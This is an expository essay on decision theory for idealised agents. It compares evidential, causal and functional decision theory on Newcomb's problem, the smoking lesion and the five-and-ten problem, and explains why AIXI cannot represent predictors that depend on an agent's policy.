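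The program format is still in use. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, describes games in which each player submits a program that chooses for them, and each program receives the other's source code as input. A program can therefore react to how its opponent is written as well as to what it returns.

Another commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* objected that the choice of a world program is arbitrary, since many programs compute the same result. The choice matters because Slepnev's agent proves theorems about the code instead of just running it, and with finite resources it may be able to prove something about one version that it can't prove about another. Two theorists could then describe the same world correctly and get different decisions from the same agent.

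Nesov replied that the definition is supposed to matter. A program without parameters defines a single constant value, and the agent's job is to reason from how that value is defined. The definition can also be a logical theory instead of a program. Its axioms define the action and the outcome, and the agent uses them to prove what each possible action implies. The commenter agreed that this removed much of the arbitrariness but noted that there are still many deductive systems to choose from. Nesov said he would not settle that choice.

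In practice, the reply helps less than it first appears to. An agent that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length may prove a theorem from one set of axioms but miss it from another set with the same consequences.

### Sequential environments with hidden states

The formats so far cover a single choice. Everitt and colleagues extend the causal graph to an agent that acts and receives percepts over many cycles. The hidden state s can influence every action and every percept, and each action and percept can influence all later ones. The theorist supplies a distribution μ of the form

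μ(s, history) = μ(s) × product over all cycles i of μ(aᵢ | s, history before i) × μ(eᵢ | s, history before i, aᵢ)

Unlike the μ of AIμ, this one includes probabilities for the agent's own actions. They must all be above zero, because an agent can't condition on an action that its model rules out.

When an agent has several choices ahead, "the news that an action brings" becomes ambiguous, and EDT splits into two theories. Under action-evidential decision theory, the agent predicts the next percept from the history and its next action. Under policy-evidential decision theory, it also conditions on all the actions it plans to take later. CDT remains a single theory. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the later actions as well does not change the prediction of the next percept, because an intervention carries no evidence about what came before it. In all three theories, the agent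 considers only plans that it would still want to carry out when the time came.

Their sequential version of the parasite problem distinguishes between the two evidential theories. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It first decides whether to see a doctor, who removes any parasite, but the agent loses 4 units of value by going. If it stays at home and is infected, it falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and loses 10 units. Otherwise it meets a kitten. A healthy agent that stays at home always meets a kitten. Petting the kitten is worth 1 unit. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. An infected agent that meets the kitten falls ill afterwards whether it pets the kitten or not.

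Both kinds of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be bad news. They therefore compare seeing the doctor, worth −4, with staying at home and not petting. An agent that has met the kitten and not petted it has a 1/21 chance of being infected, so its expected value at that point is −10/21, or about −0.48. The theories disagree about how likely the agent is to fall ill before then:

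action-evidential: 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) ≈ −4.3

policy-evidential: 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−0.48) ≈ −3.5

The action-evidential agent sees the doctor, but the policy-evidential agent takes its plan not to pet a kitten as a sign of health and stays at home. With the same model, a CDT agent expects −4.4 from staying at home and petting the kitten, so it also sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential result depends on the probabilities the model assigns to answers that have no effect. The format requires an action in every cycle, so an agent that has already fallen ill must still answer yes or no. The calculation gives each answer probability 1/2, which halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once and then gives the answer its plan prescribes. If the model gives that answer probability 0.99 instead, the chance of falling ill at once rises from 32% to 49%, staying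 at home is worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent goes to the doctor.

### What the translation decides

Once somebody has written the model, each theory gives a definite answer. Everitt and colleagues programmed all three and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
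| Newcomb with a contract | refuse, one box | refuse, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent, both boxes |
| Parasite | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Parasite with a doctor | doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet | doctor, pet |

The contract costs $300,000 and fines the agent $2,000 for taking both boxes. The agent may sign it before the prediction, so signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. The causal agent signs because it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. The evidential agents don't sign, because they expect $990,000 without it. When the agent may look into the opaque box first, the evidential agents decline to look, since they would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

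The main advantage of specifying the problem directly is that all three theories start from the same μ, so their disagreements can't come from different beliefs about the boxes or the parasite. An experimenter who let three agents learn the problem for themselves would have to find out what each one believed before comparing their choices.

The comparison assumes that μ is accurate in the respects that matter to the agent. Everitt and colleagues make this assumption explicitly because they want to study faults in planning. But the problem was first described in words, and somebody had to decide which hidden states there are and what depends on them, which can reasonably be done in more than one way.

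Suppose the predictor watches the player's face while she chooses a button, and is right 60% of the time. One theorist might reason that her expression reveals an inclination she already has. The forecast is then a hidden state (box full or box empty, with probability 0.5 each) that is correlated with her action. Another theorist might reason that her expression is part of the act of choosing, so the forecast is an imperfect response to what she does. This model has a single hidden state, and the box's contents are a chance event that follows the choice: full with probability 0.6 if she takes one box and 0.4 if she takes both.

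| | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, forecast as a hidden state | $500,000 | $501,000 | both boxes |
| CDT, forecast as a response | $600,000 | $401,000 | one box |
| EDT, either model | $600,000 | $401,000 | one box |

The two models agree on the probability of every action and of every payout given an action, so no one could distinguish them from a record of games. EDT uses only those probabilities and gives the same answer for both. CDT gives different answers because the second model moves the uncertainty about the box out of the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that this move is always possible, and that it changes a causal agent's choice wherever that agent disagreed with the action-evidential one. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the stipulation that the predictor has already filled the box rules out the second model. The face reader example has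 no such stipulation, and Everitt and colleagues leave the modeller to decide what belongs in the hidden state, since they knew of no general principle for deciding it.

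## Stipulations that conflict with what the agent knows about itself

In Everitt and colleagues' parasite problem, the model gives the agent some chance of petting the kitten, but an evidential agent never pets it, so the probabilities are wrong about the agent itself. The agent doesn't notice the error because its model contains nothing about how it makes decisions. An agent that knew how it makes decisions would have reason to doubt the probabilities. Some problems can't be given to a particular agent, however clearly the theorist states them.

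### The smoking lesion

The kitten story is a variant of a well-known problem, *Smoking Lesion*, in which a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking doesn't cause cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people without it. The agent would rather smoke than not, whether or not it gets cancer. Should it smoke?

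Suppose that a survey of 1,000 people gives these figures:

| | People | Smokers | Cancer among smokers | Cancer among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 500 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Without the lesion | 500 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 330 (66%) | 120 (24%) |

Let smoking be worth 10 units and cancer −100. An agent that follows EDT and applies the bottom row to itself calculates

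EV(smoke) = 10 − 0.66 × 100 = −56

EV(don't smoke) = −0.24 × 100 = −24

An EDT agent doesn't smoke. CDT uses the overall cancer rate of 45% for both actions, which gives expected utilities of −35 for smoking and −45 for not smoking, so it recommends smoking. The usual view is that CDT is right, because not smoking doesn't prevent cancer in this problem. EDT's defenders reply in Newcomb's problem that agents who follow EDT end up richer, but they can't give that reply here.

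The table can't be right if the 1,000 people all follow EDT, share these values and believe the table, because then none of them would smoke, with or without the lesion. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. Letting a few of them smoke by accident doesn't help. If accidents are equally common among people with and without the lesion, half of the smokers have the lesion, and 45% of both smokers and non-smokers get cancer. EDT then recommends smoking, everyone takes it up, and there is still no correlation. The frequencies that are supposed to count against EDT therefore can't arise among people who all decide by EDT in this way. They can't arise among followers of CDT either, who would all smoke, but CDT's answer doesn't depend on the correlation.

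A defender of the problem can reply that the agent need not resemble the people in the survey. They may be ordinary smokers and non-smokers who have never heard of decision theory, and the agent may be the only one who follows EDT. The table is then possible, but the agent needs a reason to apply the 66% to itself, much as Neal's former intelligence officer needed a reason to think that Cassandra's record with philosophy students applied to her.

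A commenter on *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argues that the answer depends on whether the lesion affects the agent's reasoning. If it doesn't, a decision to smoke that results from reasoning is not evidence of the lesion, and the agent should smoke. If it does, the agent may be unable to carry out some strategies, and the question of what it should do is ill-defined.

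The post relies on the "tickle defence" of EDT. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them enjoy it. An agent that notices this enjoyment already has evidence that it has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. If only people with the lesion feel the enjoyment, the agent's cancer risk is 80% either way, and EDT prefers smoking (expected utility −70) to not smoking (−80). The defence fails if the agent can't notice what it enjoys through introspection, because its action may then be its first evidence of the lesion.

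So a defender of the problem needs an agent that is uncertain about itself, and *Smoking Lesion Steelman* constructs one. A factory makes two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the others value it at −1 because of the cost. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its own values to calculate which action is best, but the part of it that holds beliefs can't observe those values or the calculation, so the robot can learn its type only from what it does.

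Suppose also that every robot occasionally smokes at random. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking would be no evidence of type, and smoke-lovers that follow EDT would choose to smoke. If all smoke-lovers smoked, a robot that smoked would almost certainly die, and they would choose not to. They therefore end up smoking at a rate between these two. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of both types, smoke-lovers smoke about one and a half times as often as the others. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover expects 10 − 60 = −50 from smoking, and also −50 from not smoking. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT always smoke, which leaves them 10 units better off than not smoking, since they die either way.

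These statistics are consistent with the population's own decisions, unlike those in the original problem. But they require a robot that acts on values it doesn't know it has, and *Smoking Lesion Steelman* admits that this is a bad design. Another commenter changed the problem so that CDT gets it wrong. The robots don't mind being destroyed, but a smoke-lover that smokes and survives becomes terribly ill. Smoking is worth 10 to it if the hunter comes and −90 if he doesn't. He always comes for smoke-lovers, so they should smoke. A smoke-lover that follows CDT thinks it has a 50% chance of being on the list, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT takes its own smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover, so it smokes.

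The commenter blames the design rather than either theory, because the robot considers that it may not be a smoke-lover but still values the outcome as a smoke-lover would. A third commenter thinks CDT is right here, because the robot has no legitimate way of knowing its type. I find the criticism of the design more convincing than either verdict on the theories.

### The five-and-ten problem

The smoking lesion conflicts with an agent's knowledge of how it decides. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent's knowledge of its own code interferes with a much simpler assumption, that it could take either of two actions. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table. The agent may take one, and it cares only about money.

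An agent that knows it will take the $10 already has trouble evaluating the alternative. If it calculates the value of taking the $5 by conditioning on that action, it must divide by the probability of the action, which is zero:

P(outcome | take $5) = P(outcome and take $5) / P(take $5) = 0/0

AIXI never faces this conflict, because the programs it uses to model its environment take its action as input. An agent that reasons about its own code as part of the world might.

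Demski and Garrabrant show how this can lead an agent to take the $5. Slightly rewritten, their agent and world are

```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    for a long time, search for proofs of
        "(agent() == 5 implies world() == x) and
         (agent() == 10 implies world() == y)"
        with x and y chosen from 0, 5, 10
    if a proof with x > y turns up:
        return 5
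    return 10
```

The agent can take $5 or $10, and it receives the amount it takes. It takes the $5 only if it proves that the $5 pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10. If its search for a proof is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

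□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search will then find a proof of it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. The second half of P therefore has a false premise, which makes it true as well.
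5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent's own axioms are strong enough to prove step 5. By Löb's theorem, they also prove P.
7. The search finds that proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Anyone who reads the world's code can see that taking the $10 would pay $10. Yet the agent has proved nothing false. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true as a material conditional because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take it because it has proved this sentence.

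Slepnev's argument about world programs does not rule this out, because it concerns a misleading proof that makes an action look good. The agent would take that action and so contradict the proof. If a proof makes an action look bad, the agent avoids the action, and nothing contradicts the proof.

One can change the agent to look for any proofs about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. It takes the $10 in this world because the straightforward proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that misleading proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If someone replaces the world's code with a complicated program that does the same thing, the agent may find the misleading proof first.

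Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can apply the same argument within that 95%. Even where uncertainty removes the division by zero, the agent's expectations can be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is almost certain to take the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do many other harmful things too. So it expects going right to turn out badly, and goes left. Its reasoning is flawed if this is the only reason it ever goes left.

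### What random exploration repairs

A better remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with a small probability ε. If ε is 1% for each bill and the agent plays 1,000 times, it takes the $10 about ten times even if it otherwise prefers the $5, and it receives $10 each time. Every action now has a nonzero probability, and the agent has data about both bills.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat the exploratory rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that whenever the agent is too sure it will take an action, it should take a different one. This also blocks the argument from Löb's theorem, because a proof that the agent will take the $5 would cause it to do something else.

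An agent can't learn from exploration what happens when it takes an action predictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals at random, the theft may go well, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly is worth punishing. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole habitually.

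Newcomb's problem has the same feature if the predictor can forecast the agent's usual choice but not its random ones. An agent that usually takes one box gets $1,001,000 when it randomly takes both. If it switches to taking both, it usually gets $1,000, and it gets nothing when it randomly takes one. In its records, taking both boxes pays more than taking one before and after the switch, although the switch costs it almost a million dollars a game. Exploration also needs many similar games, so it can't help an agent that faces a choice only once.

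Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes instead that the agent should forget some of what it knows about itself. If it knows that it maximises money and knows what the bills are worth, it has only one possible action and so nothing to decide. If it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p, every value of p is consistent with what it knows, and p = 0 is best.

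This works without any exploration, but somebody has to decide what the agent should forget. Chris_Leong gives examples but no general rule, and suggests that if no suitable information can be found, there is no decision problem.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The player sees $1,000 in one and $1,000,000 in the other, and may take both or only the one with the million. If the predictor is infallible, she can conclude that she will leave the $1,000 behind, since otherwise the million wouldn't be there. As Chris_Leong observes, it then makes no strict sense to ask what she should do, because a player who would take both boxes can't be in this position.

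The question makes sense again if the predictor is fallible. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because she can see that this pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT agrees, since her choice no longer gives her evidence about the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) recommends leaving the $1,000. Under FDT, she evaluates each choice by considering what would happen if FDT recommended it for this problem. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the large box empty.

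The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal, and explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he finds this answer "insane". He argues that the player can see the million, so taking both boxes guarantees her $1,000 more, whatever she would have seen if she followed another theory. He makes the same point about a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, he shouldn't pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

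The reply is to evaluate policies instead of single actions. A policy here specifies what the player does if she sees a full box and what she does if she sees an empty one, so there are four. Chris_Leong arrives at these policies by erasing the player's knowledge that the box is full. This leaves two consistent possibilities: she sees a million and takes it, or she sees an empty box and leaves with $1,000.

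To decide whether to fill the box, the predictor must know what a two-boxer would do on seeing the million, but if the predictor is infallible, no two-boxer ever sees it. Chris_Leong's solution is to let the predictor examine how the player responds to an input that represents a full box. A program can respond to such an input even if the situation it represents could never occur.

This detail matters more than it seems to. Schwarz's predictor fills the box if it forecasts that the player will take one box. Chris_Leong's fills it if it forecasts that she would take one box on seeing it full. The payoffs are

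| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Schwarz's rule, infallible | Chris_Leong's rule, infallible | Chris_Leong's rule, 99% accurate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| take one | take both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| take both | take one | impossible | $0 | $10,010 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

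The player in the third row does the opposite of what the box's contents suggest was predicted. Under Schwarz's rule, whatever the predictor puts in the box makes its forecast wrong, so no infallible predictor can play with her. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general case, an agent that decides to do the opposite of any prediction it hears. Either the predictor isn't accurate, or it doesn't tell the agent its prediction. For the player in the second row, a full box and an empty one would both make the forecast right, so the predictor can choose which she gets, and the problem as stated doesn't determine her payoff.

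Under Chris_Leong's rule, every policy has a definite result, and policies that leave the $1,000 behind when the box is full do far better. A commenter argued that the counterexamples in Schwarz's post are logically impossible, since a follower of CDT never sees the million. Schwarz replied that he had meant a fallible predictor. With such a predictor, followers of CDT occasionally see a full box, and in those cases they leave with more than followers of FDT would.

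The commenter had anticipated this and pointed out that such cases are rare. With 99% accuracy, one in a hundred two-boxers sees the million, compared with 99 in a hundred one-boxers. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average. He agrees that an engineer choosing a decision rule for a machine should take this into account, though the engineer would also have to consider whether anybody is out to punish machines that use FDT. But he doesn't think the average shows which choice is rational. He thinks a better test is how well each theory does in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

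The policy argument is strong as advice to someone who hasn't yet seen the boxes. It doesn't refute Schwarz, whose player has seen them. But his test requires followers of both theories to face the same full box, which can happen only if the predictor is fallible.

### False, inconsistent, and consistent only for some agents

A false statement can still pose a decision problem. A host might falsely tell a player that a closed box holds a million dollars. If she believes him, her choice will show how she decides when she has that belief. Direct specification routinely relies on this, since most of the boxes in decision theory are hypothetical.

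An inconsistent statement can't describe anybody's situation. For example, "the predictor is infallible, it forecast one box, and the player took both" can't be true of any player, whatever decision theory they use.

"The predictor is infallible and you see a million dollars" is true of some players and can't be true of others. To tell which, one has to know the player's policy as well as the statement. Similarly, the lesion statistics may be accurate for an ordinary member of the public but impossible for a member of a population that consistently follows EDT.

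The five-and-ten problem doesn't belong with any of these. Its description is true and consistent for every agent, but the agent makes a mistake when it works out what would follow from an action it doesn't take.

A theorist might stipulate in a two-boxer's world model that the predictor is infallible and that the agent sees the million in the box. If the model also correctly describes how the agent chooses, it gives the full box probability zero, because the predictor would have left the box empty. The agent then can't condition on seeing the million. The theorist can fix this by making the predictor fallible, asking the agent for a policy before it sees the boxes, or removing some of its self-knowledge. But the choice of fix can change what the agent does. It takes both boxes if the predictor is fallible, but may well not if it chooses a policy in advance.

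## Where writing the problem in fails for AIXI

Writing Newcomb's problem into AIXI's model fails because AIXI can represent a problem only as a program that takes its actions and returns percepts, and every such program describes a different problem. A stipulation about the boxes can conflict with what a two-boxer knows about itself, but not with anything in AIXI's model, which leaves out how AIXI chooses.

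### Three programs for the opaque box

A program may fill the opaque box or leave it empty before AIXI chooses, or it may set the contents only after AIXI acts.

| Program | Pays for one box | Pays for both boxes | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both, by $1,000 |
| Always-empty | $0 | $1,000 | both, by $1,000 |
| Follows-choice | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one, by $999,000 |

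Always-full and Always-empty can each include a detailed simulation of Omega, which studies a record of the robot's earlier choices and then fills the box or leaves it empty. But AIXI evaluates its options by running the same program once with each action, and Omega's forecast is the same in both runs. Taking both boxes is therefore $1,000 better in either program and in any mixture of the two, which is the same calculation CDT makes.

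AIXI takes one box in follows-choice, which has the payoffs that a one-boxer expects from a perfect predictor. But follows-choice is the trapdoor case again, with no earlier forecast, and CDT also recommends taking one box there. AIXI's choice therefore doesn't show that it agrees with one-boxers against CDT.

A theorist could also give AIXI a mixture. Let f, g and c be the shares of Always-full, Always-empty and Follows-choice, adding up to 1. Then

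EV(one box) = (f + c) × $1,000,000

EV(both boxes) = f × $1,000,000 + $1,000

AIXI takes one box whenever c is above 0.001. The theorist can turn it into a one-boxer by making it very slightly superstitious about the box. (What experience would do to that share is a separate question.)

A program can also keep the early forecast and enforce it by producing no further output if AIXI acts against it. Suppose Full-or-stop fills the box and pays $1,000,000 if AIXI takes it alone, but runs forever without output if AIXI takes both. Empty-or-stop leaves the box empty and pays $1,000 if AIXI takes both, but produces no further output if AIXI takes one. Hutter's equation counts only programs that produce percepts. If each program has a share of 0.5, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, so AIXI takes one box.

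This version is closer to Newcomb's story than Follows-choice is, since the forecast precedes the action and is correct in every history that continues. But in Newcomb's problem, a player who takes both boxes when the opaque one is full gets $1,001,000, whereas here she gets nothing then or later. Leike and Hutter mention that one can interpret an environment's stopping as the agent's death. On that reading, AIXI takes one box because it might die if it proved Omega wrong, a threat absent from the original problem.

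### No place for the policy

None of these programs makes the contents of the box depend on the player's policy, as they do in Newcomb's problem, where Omega examines the player. Newcomb's problem is a policy-dependent environment, meaning that its responses depend on the agent's policy and not only on the actions taken. More ordinary environments can be policy-dependent too. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car because they have read that its makers programmed it to give way, before it has ever given way to anyone.

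In AIXI's environments, the probability of a percept depends on the history and the present action. The policy affects only which actions occur, and how often. Take a player who takes one box with probability q. In any environment that AIXI can represent, her expected payoff in a single game is

V(q) = q × (payoff for one box) + (1 − q) × (payoff for both boxes)

Neither payoff contains q, so V is a straight line.

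Now suppose Omega knows q but not how her coin will land, and fills the box if q is at least 0.5. On average, she then earns (1 − q) × $1,000, plus $1,000,000 if q is at least 0.5. Her best policy is q = 0.5, which earns $1,000,500. Follows-choice would pay the same player $500,500 on average, and no other program of this form reproduces the jump at 0.5.

AIXI doesn't toss coins, so its q is 0 or 1, and Follows-choice then pays exactly what this Omega pays as long as the box is closed. With transparent boxes, the program has to show AIXI a full or an empty box before receiving the action. Whichever it shows, taking both is worth $1,000 more, unless the money vanishes when AIXI reaches for the other box. Chris_Leong's predictor fills the transparent box if the player, on seeing it full, would take only that box. AIXI can't represent that rule, because the rule makes an early percept depend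 on how the agent would respond to that percept.

### A theorem that AIXI escapes

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, constructs a problem that is difficult for any agent with beliefs about its own choices. He divides the agent into a part that forms beliefs by the laws of probability alone and a part that makes the decisions. The first part is never sure what the second will do, so it gives every option a probability above zero. Like EDT, the first part regards a decision as bad if another option has a higher expected reward, conditional on the agent taking that option.

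Hoang proves that, for n options, there is a problem in which the believing part must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to a bad decision. With three options, for example, the agent has to pick one of three closed boxes. Omega has the same data and the same prior as the believing part, so it can calculate the probability the believing part gives each choice. It puts a reward in the first box whose probability is at most 1/3 and leaves the other two empty, so the believing part gives a probability of at least 2/3 to picking an empty box. There must be a box with probability at most 1/3, because three probabilities above 1/3 would add up to more than 1.

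If the probabilities of the deciding part taking each box are 50%, 30% and 20%, the reward is in the second box. The believing part can work this out, but it also believes there is a 70% chance that the deciding part will take one of the others. Resolving to take the second box doesn't help. If the resolution changes the probabilities to 10%, 80% and 10%, Omega will have used those figures and put the reward in the first box. The argument still works if the agent is only nearly certain that Omega knows its data and prior, though the probability of a bad decision is slightly smaller.

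AIXI never makes a bad decision by the lights of its own model, since by definition it takes the action that the model rates highest. Hoang explains why the theorem doesn't apply to it. For an action X with reward R, AIXI's framework assumes

E[R | X and P(X) = p] = E[R | X and P(X) = q] for all p and q

so the expected reward for X doesn't depend on how probable X was. Omega's trick is to make the reward for X low when P(X) is high, and the equation rules this out.

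The equation fits AIXI a little loosely, because AIXI assigns no probability to its own actions. Hoang gives a more exact version in a footnote, which says that the environment's output can't depend on AIXI's policy, given the past and the present action. When the three-box problem is written as environments for AIXI, it becomes three ordinary problems, each with the reward in a fixed box, and AIXI picks the box most likely to hold the reward. Hoang considers this independence from policy unrealistic for any agent that is part of the world, because something else in the world could study the agent. AIXI is guaranteed to make no bad decisions only because its framework excludes the problems that would break the guarantee.

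Hoang also applies the division to Newcomb's problem, with an Omega that has all the believing part's data and possibly more. Omega arrives at a probability ω that the agent will take one box, and fills the box with that probability. Let p be the believing part's own probability of one-boxing, and σ² the variance it assigns to ω, which measures how far it expects Omega's extra data to move Omega's estimate away from p. Then

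P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between the two is σ²/(p(1 − p)). One-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing if this difference is at least the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, here 0.001.

This threshold is very low. If p is 0.5, σ only has to be about 0.016, which means that Omega's estimate is typically 48.4% or 51.6% instead of 50%. The box is then full with probability 0.5005 given one-boxing and 0.4995 given two-boxing. If Omega knows nothing that the believing part doesn't know, σ² is 0 and the agent should take both boxes. Hoang concludes that the paradox is about how much better somebody else can predict you than you can predict yourself.

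AIXI has no p or σ². A theorist could do the calculation for it and give AIμ, the agent that knows its environment from the start, the probabilities 0.5005 and 0.4995. But a mixture in which Follows-choice has a share of 0.001 produces exactly the same probabilities, and AIμ's model would not connect them with what Omega knows about the player.

### Why AIXI can't contain its own predictor

The theorist might try to restore the dependence on the policy by including AIXI's code in the program. Omega could then run the code to see what AIXI does and fill the box accordingly.

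There is no such code, because AIXI needs the total weight of all programs that reproduce the history so far to choose an action, and no computer can calculate that total in general. A computer could run the programs and add the weight of each one that outputs the right percepts, but some would still be running after a billion steps. By a classic result of Alan Turing's, no general method can tell which of these will ever output anything. The computer can therefore establish that the total is at least 0.3, say, but can't in general establish that it is below 0.4. Mathematicians call such a quantity lower semicomputable, meaning a computer can approximate it from below without knowing how close it has come.

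AIXI's expected rewards are ratios of such totals, so the estimates can go up as well as down while the computer works. To find AIXI's action, it has to decide which of two expected rewards is larger, and it may keep changing its mind without ever knowing that it has done so for the last time. As Wyeth and Hutter put it, AIXI is uncomputable to a higher degree than the environments among its hypotheses. (Researchers have proposed agents with "reflective oracles" to remove this mismatch.)

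Computable approximations have a smaller version of the same problem. An agent that runs every program up to a certain length, for up to a million steps each, needs far more than a million steps to reach a decision. None of the programs it considers can therefore finish running the agent within the step limit, though one might still get the right answer by a faster method.

Even if a program could contain an exact copy of AIXI, that would not make AIXI take one box. The copy's output would be a fixed number inside the program, and AIXI would still feed both actions to the program and compare the payoffs. Nesov's agent that controls only a parameter likewise treats predictor() as a constant. The computability gap keeps the perfect predictor out of AIXI's model, but closing the gap would not by itself let AIXI recognize that the forecast and its choice are the same computation.

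### Predicting AIXI without running it

Omega can predict AIXI without running it. It can reason that AIXI will believe either that the opaque box is already full or that it is already empty, and that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case. AIXI takes whichever action has the higher expected reward in its model, so it will take both. Omega therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and AIXI takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets $1,000.

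A short program can contain this argument, so AIXI can represent an Omega that uses it. If AIXI has learnt how Omega works and what Omega knows, it can work through Omega's reasoning and conclude before choosing that the opaque box is empty.

AIXI takes both boxes here, as a two-boxer would in Newcomb's problem. But it is in the same position as Neal's philosophy student, who could work out what Cassandra had predicted, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes in that position. Hoang reaches the same verdict for an agent that has all of Omega's data and more, provided that nothing else links the contents of the box to the choice.

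Omega could instead simulate AIXI approximately for an hour and fall back on a default if the hour runs out. AIXI can follow the simulation to its end and learn the default. It then takes both boxes, getting $1,000 if the default is an empty box and $1,001,000 if the default is a full box. In the second case, Omega is wrong. An Omega with a 99% record against human players could therefore be wrong about AIXI every time. The theorist can't assume that the 99% figure applies to AIXI, and can stipulate that it does only through programs such as Follows-choice or Full-or-stop.

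Omega's short argument also has a gap, because it assumes that AIXI gives Follows-choice a share of less than 0.1%. If the share is clearly above that, AIXI will take one box, and a sensible Omega can foresee this too. But if the share is very close to 0.1%, Omega needs AIXI's precise weights, which no program can compute.

### Changing the prior

Instead of looking for a better program, the theorist could change the weights. Leike and Hutter show that this is always permissible. Let ξ be the mixture of environments that AIXI uses, and ρ any single environment in AIXI's class. Then

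ξ′ = q × ξ + q′ × ρ

is also a universal mixture, as long as q is above zero and q + q′ is at most 1 (they also require both numbers to be fractions). Every environment keeps some weight, so an agent that plans with ξ′ is still an AIXI. The theorist can give Follows-choice a share of 99% from the start. But ρ has to be an environment that AIXI could already represent, so no choice of weights adds a policy-dependent one.

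The same freedom allows something much worse. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π and construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it. Their construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time it does anything else, it goes to "hell" and receives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

where ε is a small number above zero, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no percept can count against ν. Its share stays at 1/(1 + ε) for as long as AIXI obeys.

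If AIXI deviates from π, it gets no reward in ν and at most the maximum reward of 1 in ξ. Its expected reward for deviating is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So AIXI follows π unless it expects almost no reward from doing so (ε or less).

Suppose AIXI plays one game of Newcomb's problem in every cycle, and let π be "always take both boxes" and ε be 0.0005. The largest possible payout, $1,001,000, counts as a reward of 1, so $1,000 is a reward of about 0.001. If AIXI expects $1,000 a game from two-boxing, it will keep two-boxing, because it expects at most about $500 a game from one-boxing. Even if one-boxing were certain to bring a million in every game under ξ, AIXI could still take both boxes, because it is 99.95% sure that one-boxing leads to hell. If π is instead "always take one box", AIXI keeps one-boxing as long as it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so,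 whether or not anyone is predicting its choices.

An AIXI that reliably takes one box may therefore believe in the trapdoor, expect hell if it takes both, or have learnt that one-boxing earns more reward. The main advantage of direct specification is that the experimenter knows what the agent believes, but this holds only if the experimenter checks the agent's weights as well as its choice.

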